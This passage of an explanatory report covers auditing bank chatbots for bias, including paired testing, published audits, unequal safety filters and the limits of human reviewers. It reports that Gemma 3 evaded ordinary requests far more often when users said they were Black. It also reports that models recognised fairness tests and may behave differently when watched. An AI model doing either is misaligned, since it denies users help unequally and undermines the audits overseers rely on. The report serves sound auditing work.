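Paired testing avoids this problem. The tester sends the same question twice, changing one detail that shouldn't matter, and compares the answers. The method comes from research on discrimination by people. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) recount a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented applications for thousands of jobs. Applications under white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those under Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

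A lender could test its chatbot's answers about early repayment like this:

1. Choose a question that has the same right answer for everyone in the test. "What's the fee if I pay off my mortgage early?" qualifies, because the charge depends on the loan. "How long a mortgage can I get?" may not, because some lenders take age into account.
2. Write versions that differ in one detail. The tester might change the name in the customer's profile, put the question in a dialect or another language, or add "I'm 74" or "I'm partially sighted".
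3. Ask native speakers whether the reworded versions still mean the same thing.
4. Send each version many times, in a new chat each time.
5. Score the answers without knowing which version produced them. The scores should cover accuracy, refusals, tone and any products the chatbot suggests.
6. Compare the versions, and check that any difference is larger than chance would produce.

The invented results below come from 200 runs of four versions.

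| Answers out of 200 | "Emily" | "Lakisha" | Dialect | "I'm 74" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the 3% charge correctly | 194 | 193 | 168 | 192 |
| Mentions the free allowance | 180 | 177 | 150 | 178 |
| Declines, or gives only a telephone number | 4 | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| Advises asking a relative first | 1 | 2 | 1 | 39 |
| Suggests borrowing against the home | 2 | 1 | 2 | 47 |

The two names produce almost the same results. Dialect speakers get fewer complete answers and more telephone numbers. The 74-year-old gets accurate figures, but the chatbot often talks down to this customer and suggests a different product. Comparing accuracy alone would not detect this. The lender would have to decide whether the suggestion is helpful or amounts to steering.

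Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it mentions the allowance in 90% of its answers, regardless of who asks, two answers will differ on this point 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who sent each version once could easily mistake that difference for bias.

Comparing many groups can also make a fair system look biased. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that, even with no bias, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is on average about 2.25 times as wide as the gap between two runs of the same test. In an earlier draft, they had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

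*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends collecting the dialect versions of questions from people who speak the dialect or, if that isn't possible, using a conversion tool built on linguists' data. It advises against having a language model write them, because such models exaggerate dialects.

Software can do much of the remaining work, including the scoring. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model compare pairs of ChatGPT's answers for harmful stereotypes. Its ratings matched human ratings closely for gender but less closely for race. Automation is therefore more useful for running paired tests than for filtering single answers, though people still need to check the scores.

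### What audits of chatbots have found

Early audits found that some language models' answers changed a lot depending on a person's name. In one example from Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently*, a model suggested paying $150 when the seller's name sounded white and $75 when it sounded Black.

Eloundou and colleagues found much smaller effects in ordinary use of ChatGPT. They replayed the opening messages of real conversations under different names, covering 66 common tasks, two genders and four racial groups. Accuracy and other measures of quality did not differ significantly between groups. A grading model flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs, although the rate for the older GPT-3.5 exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. OpenAI was auditing its own product with private data, so outsiders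 can't repeat the test exactly.

Later work suggests that names are a poor test of how a chatbot treats a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. On average, names and earlier conversations led to little difference between the answers given to Black and white users. Dialect and direct statements often led to a difference, but not always in the same direction. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A bank that tested its chatbot by varying only names could conclude that it was fair and miss a problem with dialect.

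The 2025 framework paper found such a problem in a working chatbot, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. The researchers took example questions that Amazon had published, converted them into five varieties of English, and removed capitals and punctuation or added typing errors. The resulting 720 prompts included the standard English versions. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English.

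Much of the trouble came from questions that left out the word "is", which is standard grammar in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). Without it ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69%). The sample is small and Rufus may have changed since, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. A lender's chatbot with the same fault might respond to "This loan free to pay off early?" with a list of loans. Amazon could also see from this finding what to fix, which it could not have learned from a general bias score.

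There is less evidence on financial advice. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) contains 31,734 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to fictional Indian customers who made the same request. The model's projected sums and the framing of its advice changed with details such as gender, caste and district. By contrast, *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) found no large, systematic advantage for men or women in answers to real users' questions. Its results depended heavily on whether the researchers scored the answers with a numerical measure or a model judge, so a firm should probably use more than one scoring method.

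### Audits of lending decisions

Outcomes are easier to compare in lending, because a model either recommends a loan or doesn't. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. In the 2025 version, Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval. With the main model, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. They saw similar patterns in eight models from three companies, and also found disparities when a name or city suggested the applicant's race.

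An instruction to "use no bias" closed the approval gap and cut the gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Later results are less encouraging. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. The models received each application twice, once with the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area.

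Three of the models denied the original version more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the others. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood's population cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1 points. A general instruction to be fair widened another model's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

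The fourth model, Mistral-7B, looked fair judging by its decisions alone, with an average gap of 0.6 points. But when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51% of the original versions and 8% of those with a mostly white neighbourhood. An applicant can't do much with "other", but can at least learn from "too much debt" what to change. A bank that checked only its chatbot's yes or no answers would miss this difference.

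These gaps may be larger than those in practice. Agarwal and colleagues had no credit scores to give the models, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a prompt format that the models were not trained on, which could have made the fairness instructions less effective.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no clear bias in more capable models. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The test could have missed small effects, and a name is a weaker signal than a stated race or a neighbourhood. Even so, the audit is the best available evidence on recent large models,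 and it suggests that a name alone rarely changes their lending decisions much.

Names can still matter in narrower tasks. The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers asked three models which bank deposits "could be of foreign origin". The models flagged 13.3% of deposits with English names and 77% of those with non-English names. The question's wording strongly encourages judging by name, and the researchers did not measure any effect on loans. But a lender that asked for extra documents after each flag would create more work for customers with non-English names.

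### What a paired test can miss

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several identical applications under different names. The models ranked all the applicants equally and, when asked what the request was for, called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications also varied in quality, the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. A chatbot tester can reduce this risk by sending each version in a separate chat.

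Most tests also cover only the first message. A tester cannot simply replay a whole conversation under another name, because the customer's later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier answers. But longer conversations can contain more clues about the customer. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took ChatGPT users' chat histories, removed messages in which users had stated their age, gender or country, and asked a language model to infer these details from the rest. The model inferred country well, gender fairly well and age poorly. A bank chat is much shorter than these histories, but a bank may also store information from earlier chats.

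Testers can find unfairness only towards groups they thought to include. Separate tests of age and gender could both find no unfairness even if older women received worse answers than everyone else. A test of names and recognised dialects could also miss unfairness towards customers who read poorly or use a screen reader.

Paired tests can miss unfairness that comes from treating everyone identically. If a partially sighted customer receives the same scanned price list as everyone else, the test will show no difference, even though that customer cannot use the list.

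### When the filter causes the unfairness

Filters can themselves treat groups differently. The classic evidence concerns toxicity classifiers, which score text for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which showed that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. A bank that screens messages with such a classifier may refuse an ordinary question because of how the customer writes.

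Newer filters still have related faults. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and on hateful sentences without slurs or swear words. The table shows some results for Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the more capable systems.

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% |
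| Polish | 31% | 19% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% |

The filter could barely tell hateful Hindi from harmless Hindi, even though Hindi had the lowest rate of false alarms. A firm that looked only at false alarms would wrongly think the filter served Hindi speakers best. The larger systems were much better than a small one in nine of the languages but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi. The study used deliberately difficult sentences, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary bank chats, and the differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves. Two of its authors work for a company that sells safety software.

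Dialect can cause filters to block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examined filters for image generators in five varieties of English. One filter blocked harmless requests 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in standard English, while another was slightly worse at catching harmful requests in African American English.

A high overall score can hide such differences. All four classifiers in Wang and Song's test were over 95% accurate, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. Yet two missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Their written explanations often described an attack on women as personal dislike of an individual. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included hatred based on sex did not close the gap.

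Developers also train many language models to refuse some requests, which gives the models a kind of built-in filter. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's small open model Gemma 3 to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. When the user stated no identity, the model evaded about 4% of requests in standard English and about 5% in African American English. It evaded about 29% when the user claimed to be a Black man who worked as a sales executive. Refusals also became more common when the user claimed to be white, but they were 7.5 percentage points more likely when the user claimed to be Black.

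Another small model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, never refused, so the effect is not universal. The topics were also far more sensitive than mortgage fees. The study still shows how easily a firm could undercount refusals. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest, nearly 98%, were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

In smaller languages, a chatbot may give an unhelpful reply without refusing. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models often gave incomplete or garbled replies in African languages. A test that counted every unhelpful reply as caution would misclassify failures caused by poor language skills.

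Model judges can be inconsistent too. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that graded staff in 3,000 real contact-centre conversations. The researchers changed details that should not affect the grade, such as the employee's name, job title or politeness. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped, depending on the model. This measure counts flips in both directions, so it doesn't show that the judges consistently favoured anyone. The changes were also to details about the employee, not the customer. A bank that uses a judge to compare answers across groups should therefore run a paired test on the judge as well.

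### One threshold or several?

A filter can produce unequal error rates even if it applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose 40,000 of the example bank's 50,000 daily answers go to customers who write standard English and 10,000 go to customers who write in a dialect. In each group, 2% of the answers are false. The bank tuned its filter on standard English, and unfamiliar wording slightly raises the scores in dialect conversations. The invented figures below show the result.

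| | Standard English | Dialect, same threshold | Dialect, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| Good answers flagged | 1,568 | 882 | 392 |
| Recall | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| False answers let through | 176 | 24 | 44 |

With a single threshold, the bank as a whole has the same 5% false-positive rate and 80% recall as before, so its usual report would look normal. But dialect speakers are more than twice as likely to have a good answer blocked. A higher threshold for them would let through 490 more good answers a day, but also 20 more false ones.

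Real scores can shift much more than this. One toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical harmless sentence a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. But it missed 54% of the hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese.

Separate thresholds work only if the filter can distinguish good answers from bad ones about equally well in each group. If the example bank's filter did this less well in dialect, dialect speakers would be worse off whichever rate the bank kept constant. Keeping the false-positive rate at 4% might reduce recall to about 40%, while keeping recall at 78% might raise the false-positive rate to about 23%.

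Critics object that separate thresholds are themselves unequal treatment. The bank could block one answer and release another with the same score only because the customers belonged to different groups. The bank would also need to know or guess each customer's group, and guessing is unreliable. Zaman and Garimella's model misidentified half of the women as men and got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users. Bowen and colleagues note that US lenders collect data on race and other protected characteristics to check for discrimination afterwards, but are not allowed to use it when they decide on loans. Whether similar limits apply to a chatbot's filter depends on discrimination law.

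Supporters of separate thresholds for each group can reply that a single threshold treats groups unequally in practice. If a filter gives good answers higher error scores when the customer writes in dialect, the same score is weaker evidence of an error for those customers. Adjusting their threshold would then correct for this bias in the scores.

This reply is persuasive only if the measurement is at fault. If the chatbot misunderstands dialect and gives customers who use it more false answers, the filter should flag more of their conversations. To find out which explanation is right, people would have to check answers from both groups, including some the filter passed.

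Even a well-adjusted filter cannot make every measure equal across groups of customers when their true error rates differ. If 4% of answers to dialect speakers were false, compared with 2% for everyone else, a filter with 78% recall and a 4% false-positive rate in both groups would have a precision of about 45% for dialect speakers and 28% for the others. If the filter blocks answers, equalising the false-positive rate is probably more important, because it measures how often customers lose a good answer.

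The objection is weaker when the threshold depends on the language of the message. Software can usually identify the language directly, without guessing anyone's race or origin, and developers already have reason to tune a filter for each language. But language is closely linked to national origin, so setting thresholds by language still isn't neutral.

Improving the filter avoids much of the dispute because the same threshold can then apply to everyone. In *Not Safe for All*, accuracy for the worst-served dialect fell sharply when the researchers trained a filter only on standard American English, and recovered when they gave each dialect equal weight. Such training doesn't necessarily require a large model. The *AfriGuard* researchers trained a 270-million-parameter filter on English and African-language examples, and it was competitive with Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma across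 ten African languages.

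## How well do human reviewers catch errors and bias?

A filter's flag helps only if the reviewer can tell a false answer from a good one. Firms also use reviewers' judgements to measure how well their filters work, so a reviewer's mistake can let a false answer through and distort the firm's error figures. Direct tests of people who review bank chatbots seem rare. The closest experiments involve people checking a language model's answers about news articles, radiologists reading scans with AI suggestions, and banking professionals choosing between loan applicants.

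### What the reviewer has to do

Suppose a filter flags the mortgage chatbot's answer "The early repayment charge is 3%". The reviewer's screen might show the question, the earlier conversation, the answer, the passages the model received and the filter's score. To judge the answer, the reviewer has to check that the passages come from the current price list, and look up when the customer's fixed rate ends and how much the customer can still repay this year without a charge.

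A trained call-centre employee can check a chatbot's answer when the question has one right answer and the bank's records contain it. An answer to "Should I use my savings to pay off the mortgage?" is much harder to check, because the reviewer needs to understand investments and know about the customer's other debts, savings and plans, some of which the bank may have no record of.

The time a reviewer needs depends on how much there is to look up. In the experiment on news articles described below, people took 25 to 46 seconds to check a short answer against one article. *For the record*, a review of research on automatically drafted medical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The two minutes assumed earlier for a bank's answer falls between these figures.

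Even careful reviewers will miss errors if they don't look up the facts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. It caught none of the planted errors without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment did not involve people, but a person can't confirm a figure without looking it up either.

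### What people notice that filters miss

Reviewers can use knowledge that the filter lacks. A reviewer who remembers last month's price change may spot an outdated passage and can have the document removed before it misleads anyone else. A reviewer may also notice that a customer asking about early repayment has just mentioned a death in the family, or seems worried about keeping up the payments, and may need other help more than an accurate answer about the fee.

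A badly designed screen can remove this advantage. If it shows reviewers only the passages that the chatbot retrieved, they can easily miss the same outdated facts that a groundedness check misses.

Noticing a customer's distress also doesn't guarantee a good response. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group handled all its chats itself. The other handled most chats itself but supervised an AI agent that dealt with standard enquiries, which made up fewer than 10% of the total. Software handed a chat to the worker if the agent got stuck or the customer became upset, and workers could also step in on their own initiative.

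The AI agent made chats shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But ratings fell substantially for the chats the agent was allowed to handle. Workers maintained quality when they took over a technical problem, but did less well when the customer was already upset. In those chats they sent fewer messages and did less to seek information and offer solutions. Workers who stepped in early, on their own judgement, limited the damage.

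Pay may have contributed to the lower ratings, since workers earned a quality bonus only on the chats that the agent was not allowed to handle. Pay can't easily explain the difference between technical problems and upset customers, because it was the same for both. Only 17% of chats received a rating, so the customers who gave one may not have been typical. Still, the results suggest that a bank should hand a distressed customer to a human early, before the chatbot makes things worse.

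### How many errors reviewers catch

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the US public to check a language model's answers about three articles on threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had a model write plausible wrong answers, which made up about 30% of the answers.

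One group could search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
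| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in how many wrong answers they caught. People who saw explanations accepted most answers, which gives a high accuracy score when 70% of the answers are right. They were as confident in their judgements as people in the other groups.

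The wording of the explanations probably made this result worse. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected instead. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model judge that looks for errors might help reviewers more.

The example bank's filter sends reviewers 3,250 answers a day, of which 800 are false. That is about 25%, close to the share in the experiment. The filter also misses 200 false answers, which reach customers. If the bank's reviewers performed like the participants who saw paragraphs, they would catch about 650 of the 800 false answers and wrongly reject about 390 good ones, and a total of about 350 false answers would reach customers. If they performed like the participants who saw explanations, they would catch only about 325, and the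 total would be about 675. Trained staff might do better than the participants, who were members of the public paid $12 an hour to read about unfamiliar animals.

Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians edited nearly every draft they sent, though working from drafts did not consistently save time.

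Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A reviewer who confirms that the mortgage charge is 3% may not notice that the answer leaves out the free allowance unless it is on a checklist.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a bank's reviewer could release a false answer because the filter scored it well, or correct the one figure the filter highlighted and overlook another that is also wrong.

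Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

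Some researchers think such experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result and had an incentive to finish quickly. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The radiologists are an important exception, since reading mammograms was familiar work. It seems safest to assume that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it.

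Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman 2026, American Banker) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored staff overlook mistakes by models that are usually right. A reviewer at the example bank who spent two minutes on each randomly sampled answer would see a false one only once every 100 minutes on average. People who search images for dangerous objects, such as baggage screeners, tend to miss a larger share of those objects when they are rare. Neither the Irons experiment nor the mammogram experiment tested review with rare errors, because about 30% of the answers in the first were wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions after the first ten in the second.

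The evidence on workload and time is less clear. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot else to think about. Fatigue at the end of a long shift is therefore a plausible cause of errors. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes mixed findings on time pressure and concludes that its effect may depend on the task, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough if they don't use it to look things up.

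Fluent text may also discourage checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some users of language models said they checked only answers that seemed wrong or strange. They would miss a wrong fee, because "2%" looks as natural as "3%". *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Do people correct biased advice?

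The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human overseers correct discriminatory advice from AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay.

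The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. Those making lending decisions earned more if the applicant they chose repaid more, and those making hiring decisions earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums. The researchers warned the group that saw the generic model's grades that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

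The warning did not protect applicants from discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals still took on some of the generic model's bias, so people who often disagree with an AI system are not necessarily correcting its faults.

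The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their results only partly support this, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with either model. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI and feedback on whether past decisions had been right.

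The sums of money were small and the applicants' tasks were artificial, so the effects may differ in size in real lending. However, a hiring experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices shifted towards the bias in the suggestions.

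Reviewers of chatbot answers have less chance of correcting bias than the people in these experiments, who could compare applicants side by side. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its study, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A bank could do this for a chatbot by comparing what reviewers release, block and rewrite for different groups.

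### When a person and an AI do worse together

A reviewer who sees the filter's verdict is working with AI advice, and together they can be less accurate than the filter alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

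When people were better than AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when AI was better, the combination did worse than AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using the same experimental design for each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

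Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over an AI's. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews cannot tell when to overrule the AI.

Later work does not settle whether this is improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team as the 2024 analysis, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers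 checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. But the finding fits chatbot review, where software can recalculate a repayment charge more reliably than a tired employee, and the employee is better placed to ask whether the customer is in financial difficulty.

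How people interact with AI may matter too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who could discuss problems with an AI model scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than people working alone, and improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, people who only received the AI's advice gained nothing when the AI was wrong. Most review screens also give one-way advice, as a score or a flag. A reviewer who could ask the model judge which clause it relied on might catch more of its mistakes, but the study did not test answer checking in a bank.

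A bank can find out which pattern applies to it by testing the filter alone, reviewers alone, and the two together on the same answers. If it doesn't test the filter alone, it could find that the filter helps reviewers but miss that reviewers make the filter's decisions worse.

### Does human oversight give false reassurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and drew on such evidence to argue that people generally can't recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, though most of the policies rely on them to do so. Worse, in his view, the policies help to legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and that person may then take the blame. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that the algorithm is appropriate and that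 the planned oversight works, and would let the public review the evidence.

Green wrote about governments, but a bank could have the same problem. If managers believe reviewers will catch outdated fees, they have less reason to keep the price lists current.

The main response to doubts about human oversight is that it can work and that firms should test whether it does. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, but it acknowledges that oversight often fails. In its authors' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that specific case.

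Both sides therefore want evidence that reviewers catch errors before anyone relies on them. Green's argument is strongest against a rule that only requires a person to approve the chatbot's answers, and weaker against a firm that measures how many errors its reviewers catch and withdraws the chatbot from topics where they catch too few.

### Which remedies help?

Experiments support asking reviewers to judge an answer before they see the filter's verdict. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide first. But in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, participants who made an identification before receiving AI advice still switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

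Hiding the score also achieves little if the queue contains only answers that the filter flagged. A bank could mix in some answers that the filter passed, so that a reviewer can't infer the verdict. This would add work but also reveal some errors that the filter misses.

Good evidence supports showing reviewers the source text, rather than a model's argument, beside each claim. In the Irons experiment, people who saw the relevant paragraphs caught twice as many wrong answers as those who saw explanations, and worked faster than those who had the whole article. The full article may be safer for lists and summaries, though. A reviewer should therefore see the relevant clause of the price list next to the stated fee, with a link to the complete document.

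The evidence conflicts on whether explanations help people work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people improved more with AI when it explained its output, but their 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. An explanation can raise average performance and still make people more likely to accept wrong answers, which is the main concern in a review. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that quotes the clause on the free allowance may therefore help, while a general assurance that the answer is consistent with the policy may not.

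Small changes to the review screen can also affect how well reviewers catch errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, summarises a trial in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when correction took extra effort. If releasing an answer takes one click and blocking it requires a form, reviewers will probably block too few. Warnings may also help. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues in which warnings made people better at distinguishing hallucinations from genuine content.

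The case for double review, rotation and planting known errors seems to rest more on reasoning than on trials with people who review chatbot answers. Planted errors let a bank measure recall directly, because it knows which answers are false. They also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert. But they have to resemble real errors, because a reviewer who catches absurd fees may still miss omitted conditions.

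The arithmetic used earlier for two models also gives an estimate for double review. If each reviewer misses 26% of false answers and their mistakes are independent, about 7% of false answers will get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, like those of the language models discussed earlier, about 12% will. The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 9% of good answers and either can block an answer, two independent reviewers would together block about 17%. The benefit of double review will be smaller if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, since that is another form of advice.

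Crosman relays advice to rotate reviewers and to appoint a different "AI skeptic" each week to question the system. Both are easy to try, but a bank would need to measure recall before and after to know whether they work.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system, but that authority does little by itself. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation, yet the generic model's bias still affected their choices. Reviewers also need to know what justifies a rejection and be able to reject answers without missing a target for the number of reviews they complete.

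### When reviewers disagree

All these error rates assume that somebody knows which answers are false. Reviewers often disagree, and a simple percentage of agreement can hide how much. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa (*κ*), which allows for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

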